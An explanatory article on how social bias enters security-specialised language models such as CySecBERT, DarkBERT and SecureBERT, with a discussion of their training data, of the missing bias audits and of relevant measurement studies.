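# Social bias in language models trained on security text, and why it is seldom audited

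## What social bias means in a language model built for security work

A security model is a language model trained further on text about computer security, such as threat reports, vulnerability records, hacking tutorials and forum posts. Companies use these models, and general-purpose models from the large AI laboratories, to summarise alerts, sort suspicious emails and pick out the events an analyst should look at first. Social bias here means a systematic difference in how a model represents or treats groups of people, such as those defined by gender, nationality, religion or language.

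When an employee logs in to the company's email at 3:40 in the morning, a model may have to rank that login among several hundred alerts. If it ranks near the top, an analyst may go through the employee's recent activity, or software may lock the account before any human looks. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes one such product, an AI agent that acts alone to contain threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts when its confidence is high.

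The username could affect the ranking because it can suggest the employee's nationality, religion or gender. If similar names often appeared near words like "attacker" in the training text, the model may score the login higher than it would under another name. Login hours can also affect the ranking, whatever the employee's name. An employee who logs in before dawn during Ramadan will collect more alerts because the model treats those hours as odd for anybody. Running the same alert twice with only the name changed (a counterfactual test) would reveal the effect of the name but not the effect of the hours.

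### From general text to a security tool

Every security model starts with general pre-training. A developer hides parts of a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the hidden parts well. BERT, a 2018 Google model that was the basis for many early security models, learned by masked-word prediction, in which the training program blanks out about 15 per cent of the words in a passage and the model fills them in.

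*Large Language Model (LLM) for Telecommunications* (2024) reproduces a fill-in-the-blank example: "Botnets are commonly used to conduct ___ attacks against networks and services." (A botnet is a collection of hijacked computers under common control.) RoBERTa, a general model of the BERT family, fills the blank with "automated". SecureBERT, which is RoBERTa after more training on security text, fills it with "DDoS", the term for flooding a server with traffic until it fails. Each model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the answer is the most probable word. Researchers can therefore look for bias by writing a sentence about a person, blanking out the group or the action, and checking which words the model rates most probable.

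Models that write text, such as chatbots, learn through a variant of this method in which the missing word is always the next one. Models trained either way pick up stereotypes from ordinary text. *StereoSet* (2020), which measured stereotypes in BERT, RoBERTa and two other general models, found that stereotyping grew as models got better at predicting language. SecureBERT started from RoBERTa's weights, so it started with whatever stereotypes RoBERTa had learned. This inherited bias is present before the model processes any threat reports.

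The next stage is further pre-training, in which the developer continues the prediction exercise on text from one field. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020) gave the usual reason for this stage, finding that it consistently improved results on the field's own tasks, even with few labelled examples. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) describe their choices in unusual detail. They started from Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model with eight billion weights, and used a small classifier to pick about 125 million security documents from a web collection of some 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They mixed in general educational text so that the model would not lose its ordinary knowledge, removed near-duplicates, and divided the remaining 52 million documents into twenty slices by date. To control the cost, they stopped training after five slices, or about 13 million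 documents, so the classifier and then the computing budget determined whose writing the model learned from.

Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, argue that this stage can add social bias of its own, because some groups write little of the text in a given field and a careless sample will leave them out. They argue from linguistics and offer no experiment. Zalkikar and Chandra (2024), in *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality*, provide some experimental support from general models. They retrained masked-word models on new sentences and could measure the bias this introduced, which other measures tended to underestimate. Some of those sentences were already biased against disadvantaged groups, so the result shows that retraining can add bias, but not how much ordinary security text would add.

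A security model's vocabulary may also affect its social bias. *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance* (Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala, 2023) compared 39 masked-word models and listed tokenization, the way a model cuts text into pieces, among the neglected factors. *A Language Model for Text Analytics in Cybersecurity* (Aghaei, Niu and colleagues, 2022) describes SecureBERT's vocabulary, which has 50,265 entries, the same number as RoBERTa's. Of these, 17,673 are new, such as "ransomware" and "phishing", so an equal number of RoBERTa's entries were removed. If a personal name or a word for a group was among those removed, SecureBERT now splits it into pieces.

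The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the model on labelled examples or instructions for a particular task, and the model can learn bias from the labels. If analysts used to escalate alerts about foreign contractors more readily than identical alerts about permanent staff, a model trained on their decisions will learn to do the same. The labels may also come from other models. Suryanto and colleagues used an automated pipeline to turn 28,637 documents into about 266,000 practice conversations, then tuned the model on a general-purpose set of preferred and rejected answers. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) introduces machine-written text earlier in training. Instead of using a large crawl, it generates training data from a small collection vetted by experts. That probably keeps out some of the abuse found on open forums, but it gives more weight to the experts' selection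 and to the tendencies of the model that generates the text.

Bias can also enter at the last stage, deployment, even when the model has not changed. Someone decides which fields the model receives, how high a score triggers action, and who reviews the result. Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an article on a Russian security site, reports that analysts told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without the hint. The comparison did not concern social groups, but if a model's mistakes fall more heavily on one group, an analyst who relies on its verdict will pass many of them on.

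### Association bias, error-rate gaps and coverage bias

Association bias is a link, inside the model or in its text, between a group and a trait or act. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, define it as a change in the model's next-word probabilities when only the word for the group is changed. They separate this from associations that a model ought to have. In a sentence about a man performing surgery, the word "surgery" should make "doctor" more likely, but the word "man" should not.

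Social bias is harder to distinguish from knowledge of the subject in security text. Threat reports attribute attacks to states, so a model that connects a country's name with intrusions has partly learned what the reports are about. The connection becomes a social bias when the model extends it to people who share only a nationality with the attackers. For example, a model shows this bias if it predicts a crime more readily after "The Russian accountant opened the file and" than after "The Danish accountant opened the file and".

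An error-rate gap is a difference in how often a system is wrong about different groups. Suppose a hypothetical detector flags 20 of 1,000 harmless emails from native English speakers and 60 of 1,000 harmless emails from people who learned English as adults. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags, is 2 per cent for the first group and 6 per cent for the second. To find such a gap, an auditor needs to know which emails were harmless and who wrote them, and companies often don't know one or the other.

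Coverage bias means the training text leaves out some groups' experiences or overrepresents others'. Aghaei and colleagues collected SecureBERT's text from security vendors, trade news sites, research conferences and public bodies, and treated English as the language of the field. If those sources seldom describe fraud against Swahili speakers, a model trained on them will contain little information about the messages used in it, and can serve the victims badly even if it has learned no hostile associations about them.

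Grieve and colleagues draw a related distinction between stereotyping harms, which can affect people who never use the system, and quality-of-service harms, where the system works worse for some of its users. Coverage bias often causes quality-of-service harms, which appear as error-rate gaps. But one kind of bias can occur without another. A tool that removes names from alerts before the model receives them may keep a strong association from affecting decisions, and the Ramadan login produces an error-rate gap with no association at all. An auditor who measures only one kind of bias can therefore report finding none in a system that treats people unequally.

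Security papers also use "bias" and related words for things unrelated to groups of people. Aghaei and colleagues write of "biasing" SecureBERT's weights, meaning that they add a little random noise so that words like "virus" can shift towards their computing sense. In *SecureBERT 2.0* (Aghaei, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the "minority subdomains" are topics such as hardware security. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity*, relay a complaint that research on finding software flaws relies too heavily on C and C++ code. A model may also favour one vendor's products or recognise only attack patterns from its training data. Correcting such defects does not in itself reduce social bias, though the two problems can overlap, as when a model knows little about cheap phones and so fails people who can't afford other ones.

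### The models in use in 2026

Encoders, the small models of the BERT line, turn text into lists of numbers that other software uses to search, sort or label. They do not write prose. SecureBERT 2.0, the current version, was trained on about 13.6 billion tokens of text. On unseen sentences, its top prediction was right 56 per cent of the time for hidden nouns and 45 per cent for hidden verbs. Older encoders stay in use for years. Cisco, the network and security company that now develops SecureBERT, says the 2022 version is still used at the CyberPeace Institute and in TRAM, a tool that matches threat reports to a catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE.

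Further-trained open-weight models are larger and write text. "Open-weight" means that the developer publishes the weights, so a company can run the model on its own machines and keep its incident data in-house. Examples include *RedSage*, *MiST* and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, and *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) lists many others. Some are used on live alerts. Cisco has put a version of Foundation-Sec-8B into Splunk Enterprise Security, its alert-handling product, where it replaced a general model almost nine times its size and now writes the alert summaries and recommends next steps. According to Cisco, analysts also used a reasoning version on real incidents at the company's 2026 conference in Amsterdam.

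General frontier models are the large commercial and open-weight systems that people also use outside security work. *CyberFactory* (2026) credits the open-weight ones with strong security skills, and many teams need nothing more specialised. Price is one reason to choose a smaller model. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) reports that, in Cisco's own tests, the company's small Antares models scanned 500 code repositories in about 15 minutes for under a dollar, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took five hours and cost over $100.

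A bias result for one of these kinds of model does not carry over to the others. A general model has had no separate round of security training, so auditing it cannot show what that training adds. Researchers can read the probability an encoder assigns to each masked word, but outsiders mostly have to test a closed commercial model by sending it matched inputs and comparing the answers.

### Whether technical text has people in it

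People appear in most kinds of security text, though in very different numbers. A model seems unlikely to learn much prejudice from a Linux manual or other text about ports, patches and memory errors. Command-line manuals and cheat-sheets make up more than half of the tokens in the hand-picked collection that Suryanto and colleagues sorted by subject. But of the 98,411 documents behind the first SecureBERT, 85,953 were blog posts and news items, and filtered web text supplies about nine-tenths of the words in its successor.

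| Kind of text | People in it |
|---|---|
| Threat intelligence (written analysis of attackers, their methods and targets) | Suspected attackers, often with a country attached; victims |
| Security news and blogs | Suspects, victims, company staff |
| Emails, including phishing samples | Senders and recipients |
| Forum and social media posts | Authors, and whoever they write about |
| Incident reports, alerts and login records | Employees, sometimes as suspects |
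| Vulnerability records, manuals and code | Hardly anyone beyond a credited author or finder |

Developers remove some personal information from training text, and the web collection behind *RedSage* had been cleaned this way. But this cleaning is meant to remove details that identify an individual, so it can leave in a sentence about "Nigerian scammers," which doesn't identify anyone in particular.

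The objection also covers only what a model learns from security text. The general model that a security model is built on learned from text full of people, and the alert about the 3:40 login includes a username regardless of what was in the training data. Training on security text might weaken an inherited stereotype, leave it unchanged, or make it harder to notice, and only measuring the model in question can show which.

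## CySecBERT, released without an analysis of social bias

CySecBERT is an encoder that a research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt made by training BERT further on security text. In the preprint that introduced the model, *CySecBERT* (2022), the group warned that it had not analysed social bias in the model or its training data. Bayer, Kuehn and colleagues (2024) repeated the warning almost word for word in the journal version. They published both the model and the data, so outsiders can trace how bias might have got in, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

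### The training text

Bayer and colleagues drew on four sources that security staff use in their work.

| Source | Entries | Tokens | Average tokens per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | about 4 million | 179 million | 45 |
| Posts from 38 security blogs and news sites | 151,000 | 169 million | 1,100 |
| Research papers on cryptography and security, from the preprint server arXiv | 16,000 | 167 million | 9,900 |
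| Descriptions in the US National Vulnerability Database | 171,000 | 12 million | 71 |

Tweets make up about 93 per cent of the entries but only a third of the 528 million tokens. Which share matters more depends on how the training program handled long documents, which the article does not describe. BERT takes in at most 512 tokens at a time. Tweets supplied about a third of the training text if the program split each paper into pieces and used them all, but far more if it kept only the opening of each document.

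The group collected English tweets that contained at least one of fourteen search terms, which came from members of CERTs, the emergency teams that respond to security incidents. Some of these terms, such as "netsec" and "bugbounty", rarely occur outside the trade. Others were "security", "threat", "vulnerability", "hacking" and "soc". The group added separate collections about particular breaches, such as the one affecting Microsoft's Exchange email servers.

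A search for "security" also finds posts about border security, social security and security guarantees for a country at war. One for "threat" finds posts that call migrants or a religious minority a threat, and either word can turn up in an argument about policing. "Soc", here short for security operations centre, is also an American abbreviation for "students of color". These examples are inferences from the search terms, and the corpus may contain many such posts or few. Bayer and colleagues confirm only that the tweets include emotional and off-topic content.

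A fairly small number could still matter, because the search selects an unrepresentative sample of what people write about a group. Suppose that 1,000 tweets mention refugees, and 950 of them are about housing, school or football and contain none of the search words. The other 50 debate whether refugees are a threat to security. The search keeps only those 50, so almost every tweet about refugees in the corpus contains "threat" or "security". When the training program hides the last word of "refugees are a threat", the model learns to assign a higher probability to "threat" after "refugees". Tweets that reject the claim may teach it a weaker version of the same link, since they also put these words close together.

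The share of off-topic posts in a keyword collection varies with the keyword. Kwon (2023), in *Annotated Tweet Datasets for Cyberattack Relevance*, labelled a sample of 2,000 tweets and found that 528 (26 per cent) were about cyberattacks. Kwon had built the list of relevant terms from tweets containing "exploit", which, like "threat", has an everyday meaning. The figure does not apply to CySecBERT, whose data was collected with different search terms and covered more than attacks, but it makes it hard to assume that off-topic posts are negligible.

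Bayer and colleagues also kept retweets, and edited the text as little as possible so that the model would learn from language in its natural form. They say they removed duplicates from the blogs, but don't mention doing so for the tweets. If they left the duplicates in, a slogan that 500 people retweeted appears 500 times in the training data.

The closest comparison comes from general models. *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data* (Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados, 2024) tested versions of RoBERTa trained further on everyday tweets from 2020 to 2022. The training data left out retweets, near-duplicates and tweets from the busiest 1 per cent of accounts, which were assumed to include many bots. Every model still had social biases. The overall level barely changed over the two years, which suggests that training on more tweets doesn't always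 increase bias. But religious bias rose from 51 to 63 on one of the two test sets, where 50 means no preference for stereotypes, so a stable average can hide a change for one group. These tweets were about daily life, and training on a corpus selected for words like "threat" could give different results.

The Darmstadt group checked its corpus with word clouds, in which more frequent words appear larger, and found a clear association with security. That result was close to certain, because nearly every tweet had to contain one of the search words. A few thousand posts about migrants would not be visible in a word cloud.

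### What the group tested

Bayer and colleagues compared CySecBERT with the original BERT on five kinds of security task and on *SuperGLUE* (2019), a set of eight tests of general reading and reasoning. Most of the scores below are F1, a single number that accounts for both missed items and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The silhouette score is higher when clusters are tighter and further apart.

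| Task | BERT | CySecBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether two security terms are similar (F1) | 0.438 | 0.638 |
| Grouping tweets about Log4j, a common piece of logging software, into nine clusters (silhouette) | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| Tagging software names in vulnerability records (F1) | 0.884 | 0.887 |
| Recognising tweets about cybersecurity (F1) | 0.878 | 0.888 |
| Picking out tweets useful to experts during the Exchange breach (F1) | 0.860 | 0.887 |
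| SuperGLUE (overall score) | 0.601 | 0.547 |

The gains are large on tasks that depend on security vocabulary and small elsewhere. None of the tasks compares results across groups of people. The researchers could have labelled the test tweets by the author's first language or country and checked whether CySecBERT misses useful warnings from some authors more often than from others. They also didn't consider social bias when choosing the final settings. They trained seven trial versions and compared them on two scores, one for answering general yes-or-no questions and one for the Exchange tweets.

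SuperGLUE includes a gender test, Winogender, which the article does not report. It pairs sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she", and measures how often a model gives the same answer to both. Running it might not have shown whether CySecBERT is biased. In the original SuperGLUE results, a larger BERT gave matching answers in 97.8 per cent of pairs but was right only about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. A model that gives the same answer to everything gets a perfect score for equal treatment. According to *SuperGLUE*, a poor result is clear evidence of gender bias, but a good one does not show that a model is unbiased.

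### What CySecBERT may have kept from BERT

Bayer and colleagues ran SuperGLUE to check for catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what a model had already learned. They expected some loss, and took the drop in score from 0.601 to 0.547 as a sign that most of the general knowledge had survived.

That reading is reasonable, but the scores support it less strongly than they first appear to. Always giving the most common answer scores about 0.471 on SuperGLUE. BERT beats that by 13 points, and CySecBERT by less than 8. On COPA, a test of picking the likelier cause or effect of an event, the score dropped from 0.606 to 0.486, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. However, the eight task scores in the article average 0.562 for BERT and 0.551 for CySecBERT, a much smaller gap than the one between the overall scores. This may be because some tasks have two measures and the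 article prints only one of them. Either way, CySecBERT retains a good part of what BERT had learned.

CySecBERT may also have kept BERT's stereotypes because its further training was deliberately light, with small adjustments to the weights and about a tenth as much text as BERT had. A language model does not store prejudice separately from grammar and facts, so further training cannot simply erase the prejudice and leave the rest intact. Masked-word training changes a model mainly where it predicts the new text badly, so training on vulnerability records and papers on encryption does little to change its predictions about nurses or Muslims.

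CySecBERT was built on a model with documented biases. The Darmstadt group started from *BERT base model (uncased)*, and the page for that exact version on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, lists examples. The model's top answers for the blank in "The man worked as a ___" are carpenter, waiter and barber. With "woman" in place of "man", they are nurse, waitress and maid, with "prostitute" fourth. Hugging Face warns that this bias will affect every fine-tuned version of the model.

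Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) measured such preferences more systematically in *CrowS-Pairs*. They collected 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and the same sentence about mansions. For each pair, they hid the shared words one at a time and checked which group made those words more probable. A model without the stereotypes would score the stereotyping sentence higher in half the pairs. BERT did so in 60.5 per cent of all pairs, 62.9 per cent of those about nationality and 71.4 per cent of those about religion. Crowdworkers in the United States wrote the sentences, so the scores reflect American stereotypes and may miss those common in security work, such as the link between Nigerians and email fraud.

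The evidence is mixed on whether inherited associations affect a finished tool. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found, in experiments with image classifiers, that biases tend to outlast fine-tuning even when the new data does not contain them. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) found that the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation in a text classifier's bias, on tasks that included guessing people's occupations from online biographies. By that account, the labels a company uses to fine-tune CySecBERT would matter more than what the model inherited from BERT. But changing the associations in the fine-tuning data altered behaviour only in models that had no pre-training, and then only sometimes, so cleaner labels may not be enough to fix a pre-trained model like CySecBERT.

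Further pre-training can also reduce bias. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) describes continuing BERT's training on news sentences about people's jobs, each paired with a gender-swapped copy. The Darmstadt group did no such balancing, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit in CySecBERT.

### The ethics statement

In their ethics statement, Bayer and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly focus on and analyze social biases" in the data or the model. This disclosure is useful because a reader might otherwise assume that they had checked for bias and found none.

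They also suggest that the omission may do little damage in most uses. That is hard to dispute for a tool that pulls version numbers out of vulnerability records. But they offer no evidence about which uses are common, and they present the model as a building block for all security-related tasks. They wanted it to keep its general language so that it could handle text that mixes security with law, policy or management, much of which is about people. The number of uses is also a poor measure of harm, since a single email filter can affect everyone who writes to a large company.

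Later in the statement, the group warns against using the model where bias matters a great deal and discrimination could have serious consequences, but gives no examples. A team that ranks employees by how suspicious their messages look should realise that the warning applies to it, but a team that selects tweets for analysts might not, even if its model misses reports written in unfamiliar English.

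Finally, Bayer and colleagues "transfer the thinking to the user of the model", citing earlier discussions in the open-source community. There is a real argument for this. The user knows what the tool will decide and about whom, and chooses the labels and the score that triggers an alert. Nobody can measure an error-rate gap until the user has made those choices. A university group also has little control over how others use a model that anyone can download.

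The argument is much weaker for association bias, which is present in the shared model before anyone deploys it. One team could measure it once for everybody. If developers leave it to users, each user has to repeat the work or hope that somebody else did it. Many could not do it easily, since Bayer and colleagues chose a small model because most security teams lack the resources to run large ones, and they leave the bias analysis to those same teams. Training one version of CySecBERT took about four days on four graphics processors. Scoring it on the 1,508 pairs from Nangia and colleagues, which had been public for two years when the preprint appeared, would have taken almost no computing time by comparison.

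"The user" also doesn't include the people the system assesses. An employee whose email ends up in quarantine never downloaded CySecBERT and has probably never heard of it.

Bayer, Kuehn and colleagues repeat the warning on the model card, where developers will see it before they download the model. It was downloaded 817 times in one month in early 2026. PEASEC, the Darmstadt research group, lists the dataset on its public GitHub page, and Bayer, Kuehn and colleagues anticipate in the journal article that other researchers will search it for unintended biases. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published bias analysis of the dataset or the model.

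*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds mentions of social groups in training text and classifies how favourably the text treats each one. The paper tests it on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Running the program on the CySecBERT tweets and on a random sample of tweets from the same period would show whether searching for words like "threat" brought in unusually hostile posts. If the dataset stores only tweet IDs, however, the check would miss tweets that have since been deleted.

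## DarkBERT and how further training changes what a group's name predicts

Jin, Jang and colleagues (2023) built DarkBERT by training the encoder RoBERTa further on pages from the dark web, which people can reach only through software such as Tor that hides the addresses of visitors and sites from each other. Security companies monitor the dark web for stolen data and new malware. CySecBERT's makers did not look at how the words a model predicts after the name of a nationality can depend on its training text, but the DarkBERT paper includes an example.

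### The training text

Jin and colleagues used a crawler that started from public lists of dark-web addresses, followed links and collected about 6.1 million pages in English. They dropped pages shorter than 500 characters or longer than 10,000, which were mostly error messages, log-in screens and lists of keywords. They then used a classifier to sort the remaining 5.4 million pages by subject, and pornography accounted for 42 per cent. To stop one subject from dominating, they deleted duplicates and randomly removed pages from the largest subjects, which left about 1.7 million pages.

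| Subject | Share of the text before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 47% | 17% |
| Hacking | 17% | 4% |
| Drugs | 8% | 13% |
| Violence | 6% | 16% |
| Finance, cryptocurrency, electronics, gambling and weapons | 22% | 50% |

This balancing nearly tripled the share of text about violence. The share about hacking fell to 4 per cent, partly because three-quarters of the hacking text consisted of duplicates. Pornography and violence together now make up a third of the corpus, and writing on both subjects often describes people by gender, race or nationality. Some of it is probably abusive, though Jin and colleagues do not estimate how much.

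DarkBERT's developers replaced email addresses, web links, IP addresses and cryptocurrency addresses with placeholders, but kept the names of nationalities. They also deleted every character outside a set of 256 that covers English and most western European languages. The Spanish surname Muñoz survives this step, but the Turkish surname Yıldız becomes "Yldz" wherever the writer used Turkish letters. DarkBERT can't have learned much, good or bad, about Turkish names from such fragments.

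DarkBERT's further training was much heavier than CySecBERT's, which was deliberately light. The settings in the DarkBERT paper's appendix imply that training went over the corpus dozens of times, so it could have changed far more of what RoBERTa had learned.

The ethics section covers privacy, illegal media and the treatment of annotators. The crawler saved only text, so the researchers avoided downloading illegal images, and they paid both annotators equally. Neither this section nor the appendices discuss stereotypes or hateful text. The researchers did run fill-in-the-blank tests on the finished model to check that it would not reveal private information, and the same method is suitable for finding stereotypes.

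### The "Dutch" example

Jin and colleagues hid the word "MDMA" in the title of a listing for ecstasy pills, "25 X XTC 230 MG DUTCH MDMA PHILIPP PLEIN". The pills carry the logo of Philipp Plein, a fashion brand. They compared DarkBERT's predictions for the hidden word with those of a BERT model that other researchers had trained on a Reddit forum about drugs.

| Model | Top ten predictions |
|---|---|
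| DarkBERT | pills, import, md, dot, translation, speed, up, oxy, script, champagne |
| BERT trained on Reddit | -man, champion, singer, rider, driver, sculptor, producer, manufacturer, -er, citizen |

Jin and colleagues present this as a success. They say that an occupation usually follows "Dutch" on the ordinary web, so the Reddit model filled the gap with occupations such as singer and sculptor. Those words don't help an analyst who is trying to learn what dealers call their products. An analyst who didn't know that "Champagne" is a drug name on the dark web could learn it from DarkBERT.

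The same shift could do harm if a company later used the model to score people. Suppose a company fine-tunes DarkBERT on a few hundred labelled emails to detect drug dealing among its staff. If further training has linked "Dutch" with "pills" and "speed", the sentence "My Dutch colleague will bring the samples" may score higher than the same sentence about a Danish colleague. The link with drugs is useful information about the market when "Dutch" describes a product, as in the listing, but it is not evidence of what a Dutch colleague has done.

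One example does not prove that DarkBERT has a general bias against Dutch people, or against anyone. The title also contains "XTC" and "MG", which might have produced the drug words even without "Dutch". The example also doesn't compare one model before and after training, because the Reddit model started from BERT and DarkBERT from RoBERTa. It may also make DarkBERT look better than it is. In a larger test on drug names and slang, 60 per cent of the top ten suggestions from a version of DarkBERT were correct, against 40 per cent for the Reddit model, but in the top fifty the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. Jin and colleagues attribute the lower top-fifty score to an answer key that lacked dark-web slang.

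A fairer test would compare DarkBERT with RoBERTa. The two models share a vocabulary, so they split every name and nationality into the same pieces, which is not true of RoBERTa and SecureBERT. A researcher could give both models "The Dutch man was arrested for ___" and "The Dutch man works as a ___", then repeat the sentences with "Danish", "Russian" and "Nigerian". If words for crimes were more probable with some nationalities than others, and the gap was wider in DarkBERT than in RoBERTa, the dark-web training would have added an association bias. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

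### Whose harm makes a thread "noteworthy"

Jin and colleagues also tested DarkBERT on picking out the forum threads that deserve an analyst's attention, a job that security companies pay people to do. They collected 1,873 threads posted between July 2021 and March 2022 on RaidForums, a large hacking forum, and on related sites. Two researchers from a threat intelligence company helped to set the labelling rules, then applied them and labelled 249 threads, or 13 per cent, as noteworthy.

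A thread qualified if it shared confidential company material or private information about individuals, such as medical records and passports. It also qualified if it distributed serious malware or vulnerabilities that affected popular software or organisations. The researchers focused particularly on large companies, public institutions and industries because they wanted to find threads that could harm many victims, which is a sensible way to use an analyst's limited time.

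The emphasis also affects whose harm the model learns to detect. Suppose one thread offers an airline's customer database and another offers the client list of a small shelter for women who have left violent partners. The second leak could get somebody killed. An annotator might include it under the rule on private information, or skip it because the shelter is small. If annotators usually skip such threads, the model learns to rank them low, and people who depend on small charities and clinics get fewer warnings. This can happen even if no annotator is prejudiced against them. Vendors of threat reports make a similar choice when they decide which attacks to write about.

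Ordinary accuracy tests would miss the problem because their labels follow the same rule, so a model that ignores the shelter would be marked correct.

High agreement between annotators does not rule it out either, because two colleagues from one company may consistently overlook the same victims. The two researchers first labelled the same 150 threads and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.704. Kappa measures how consistently two people apply a rule, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If the usual 13 per cent of those threads were noteworthy, the researchers disagreed on about ten threads in a set with only about twenty noteworthy ones. They later resolved their disagreements by discussion.

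The victim's size influenced the labels. Jin and colleagues mention that web links and email addresses can show whether a victim is a leading global company, and that masking them can make noteworthy threads harder to distinguish. The better version of DarkBERT found only 45 per cent of the noteworthy threads, while RoBERTa found less than 20 per cent. An auditor could test whether small victims are over-represented among the missed threads by having a sample relabelled according to how badly each leak might hurt the people in it, regardless of the organisation's size.

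### What news articles and partisan tweets did to other models

Experiments on general models show more directly how new text can change associations with groups. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, collected about 2,000 stereotypes from search engine suggestions for unfinished questions such as "Why are Asian parents so". They then gave language models similar questions with the last word hidden.

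Some words, such as "good", are probable after almost any group. To correct for this, the researchers scored each word as log(P₁/P₂), where P₁ is its probability when the question names the group and P₂ is its probability when the group is hidden as well. "Strict" gets a high score for parents if it is much more probable after "Why are parents so" than after the same question with "parents" hidden.

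The researchers trained five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on 4,354 articles from each of five news outlets in turn. They call this fine-tuning, but the models learned by predicting hidden words, so it was small-scale further pre-training. One pass over the articles changed what the models associated with groups, and some changes appeared after about 1,000 articles. After training on Fox News or Breitbart, a model linked black women with "violent", which it did not do after training on the other outlets. RoBERTa associated the police with "cold" and "inept" after training on the New Yorker, and with "polite" and "loyal" after training on Fox News.

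The result from Reuters, a news agency, is the closest to security work. After training on Reuters articles, BERT completed a question about what Russia is good at with "hacking". A threat analyst might call that knowledge rather than bias, since the question is about a country, not its people. Choenni and colleagues did not test whether the model also treated individual Russians as more likely to be hackers. The same training reduced the number of common human stereotypes that BERT reproduced, so an average score would have improved and hidden the new link with hacking. Choenni and colleagues warn that they examined only a few examples and that firm conclusions about particular outlets would need more work.

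In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) measured a broader tendency to favour "us" over "them". They had each model write at least 1,000 usable sentences beginning "We are" and as many beginning "They are", and a separate program labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. They then further trained twelve fairly small models to predict words in tweets from US Republicans or Democrats, and repeated the test.

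| Comparison within each model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How much likelier a "We are" sentence was to be positive than a "They are" sentence | 86% | 361% |
| How much likelier a "They are" sentence was to be negative than a "We are" sentence | 82% | 550% |

These percentages refer to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An increase of 550 per cent makes the odds 6.5 times as high. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's "We are" sentences are negative, which is odds of 1 to 4. About 31 per cent of its "They are" sentences would then be negative with the ratio from before the training, and about 62 per cent with the ratio from after it. The share of negative "They are" sentences therefore roughly doubles in this example, a large change but much smaller than "550 per cent" suggests. For simplicity, the example keeps the "We are" sentences fixed, but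 in the experiment both kinds of sentence became less positive.

Partisan tweets are a more extreme case than most security text, because their writers often praise their own side and attack the other, which is what the test measures. A vulnerability record contains no "we" or "they". Threat reports describe a hostile "they", but it is usually a particular gang or intelligence service. The forum posts in DarkBERT's corpus and the tweets in CySecBERT's probably fall in between. The test also names no nationality or religion, so a security model could do badly on it without being prejudiced against Russians or Muslims.

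Hu and colleagues found that filtering the tweets could prevent the increase in bias, but only if the filtering was thorough. They trained the smallest GPT-2 model on several filtered versions of the tweets. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us" or half of the negative ones about "them" lowered the bias only slightly. Removing all of both kinds lowered it to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below. A security developer who filters out only the most obvious abuse might therefore see little benefit.

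### Bias before and after specialisation

Findings from 2025 and 2026 are less alarming, though few studies compare the same model before and after it specialises. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 versions of general models, saved at different points in training. In one open model, OLMo 2 1B, stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pre-training. Later stages, including training on instructions, changed the overall level very little.

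None of those stages specialised the model in a technical field, so the result may not hold for a narrow corpus like DarkBERT's. The result also fits the experiments on news, which found changes for particular groups. Yahia and colleagues found that models preferred a stereotype more strongly when its words appeared together more often in the training text. In the same way, a corpus full of drug listings could link "Dutch" with pills.

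In medicine, fine-tuning clearly reduced the effect of patients' demographic details on one general model's decisions. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports on tests in which only those details changed. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, kept its decision in 84.5 per cent of the tests before fine-tuning and 96.5 per cent after. One reason may be that task training teaches a model which details matter for the decision. But MedGemma-27B-Text-IT, a medical model, kept its decision in only 25.4 per cent of the tests, so medical specialisation does not guarantee consistency. As with the gender test in SuperGLUE, a high figure does not prove that a model's decisions are good.

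Two specialised models also did well on a test of African stereotypes. In *AfriStereo*, Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) asked 107 volunteers from Nigeria, Kenya and Senegal for stereotypes and paired each of the 1,163 they supplied with its opposite. Nine general models preferred the stereotype in 63 to 78 per cent of pairs. FinBERT, a financial model, did so in 50 per cent and BioGPT, a biomedical one, in 55 per cent, neither significantly different from no preference.

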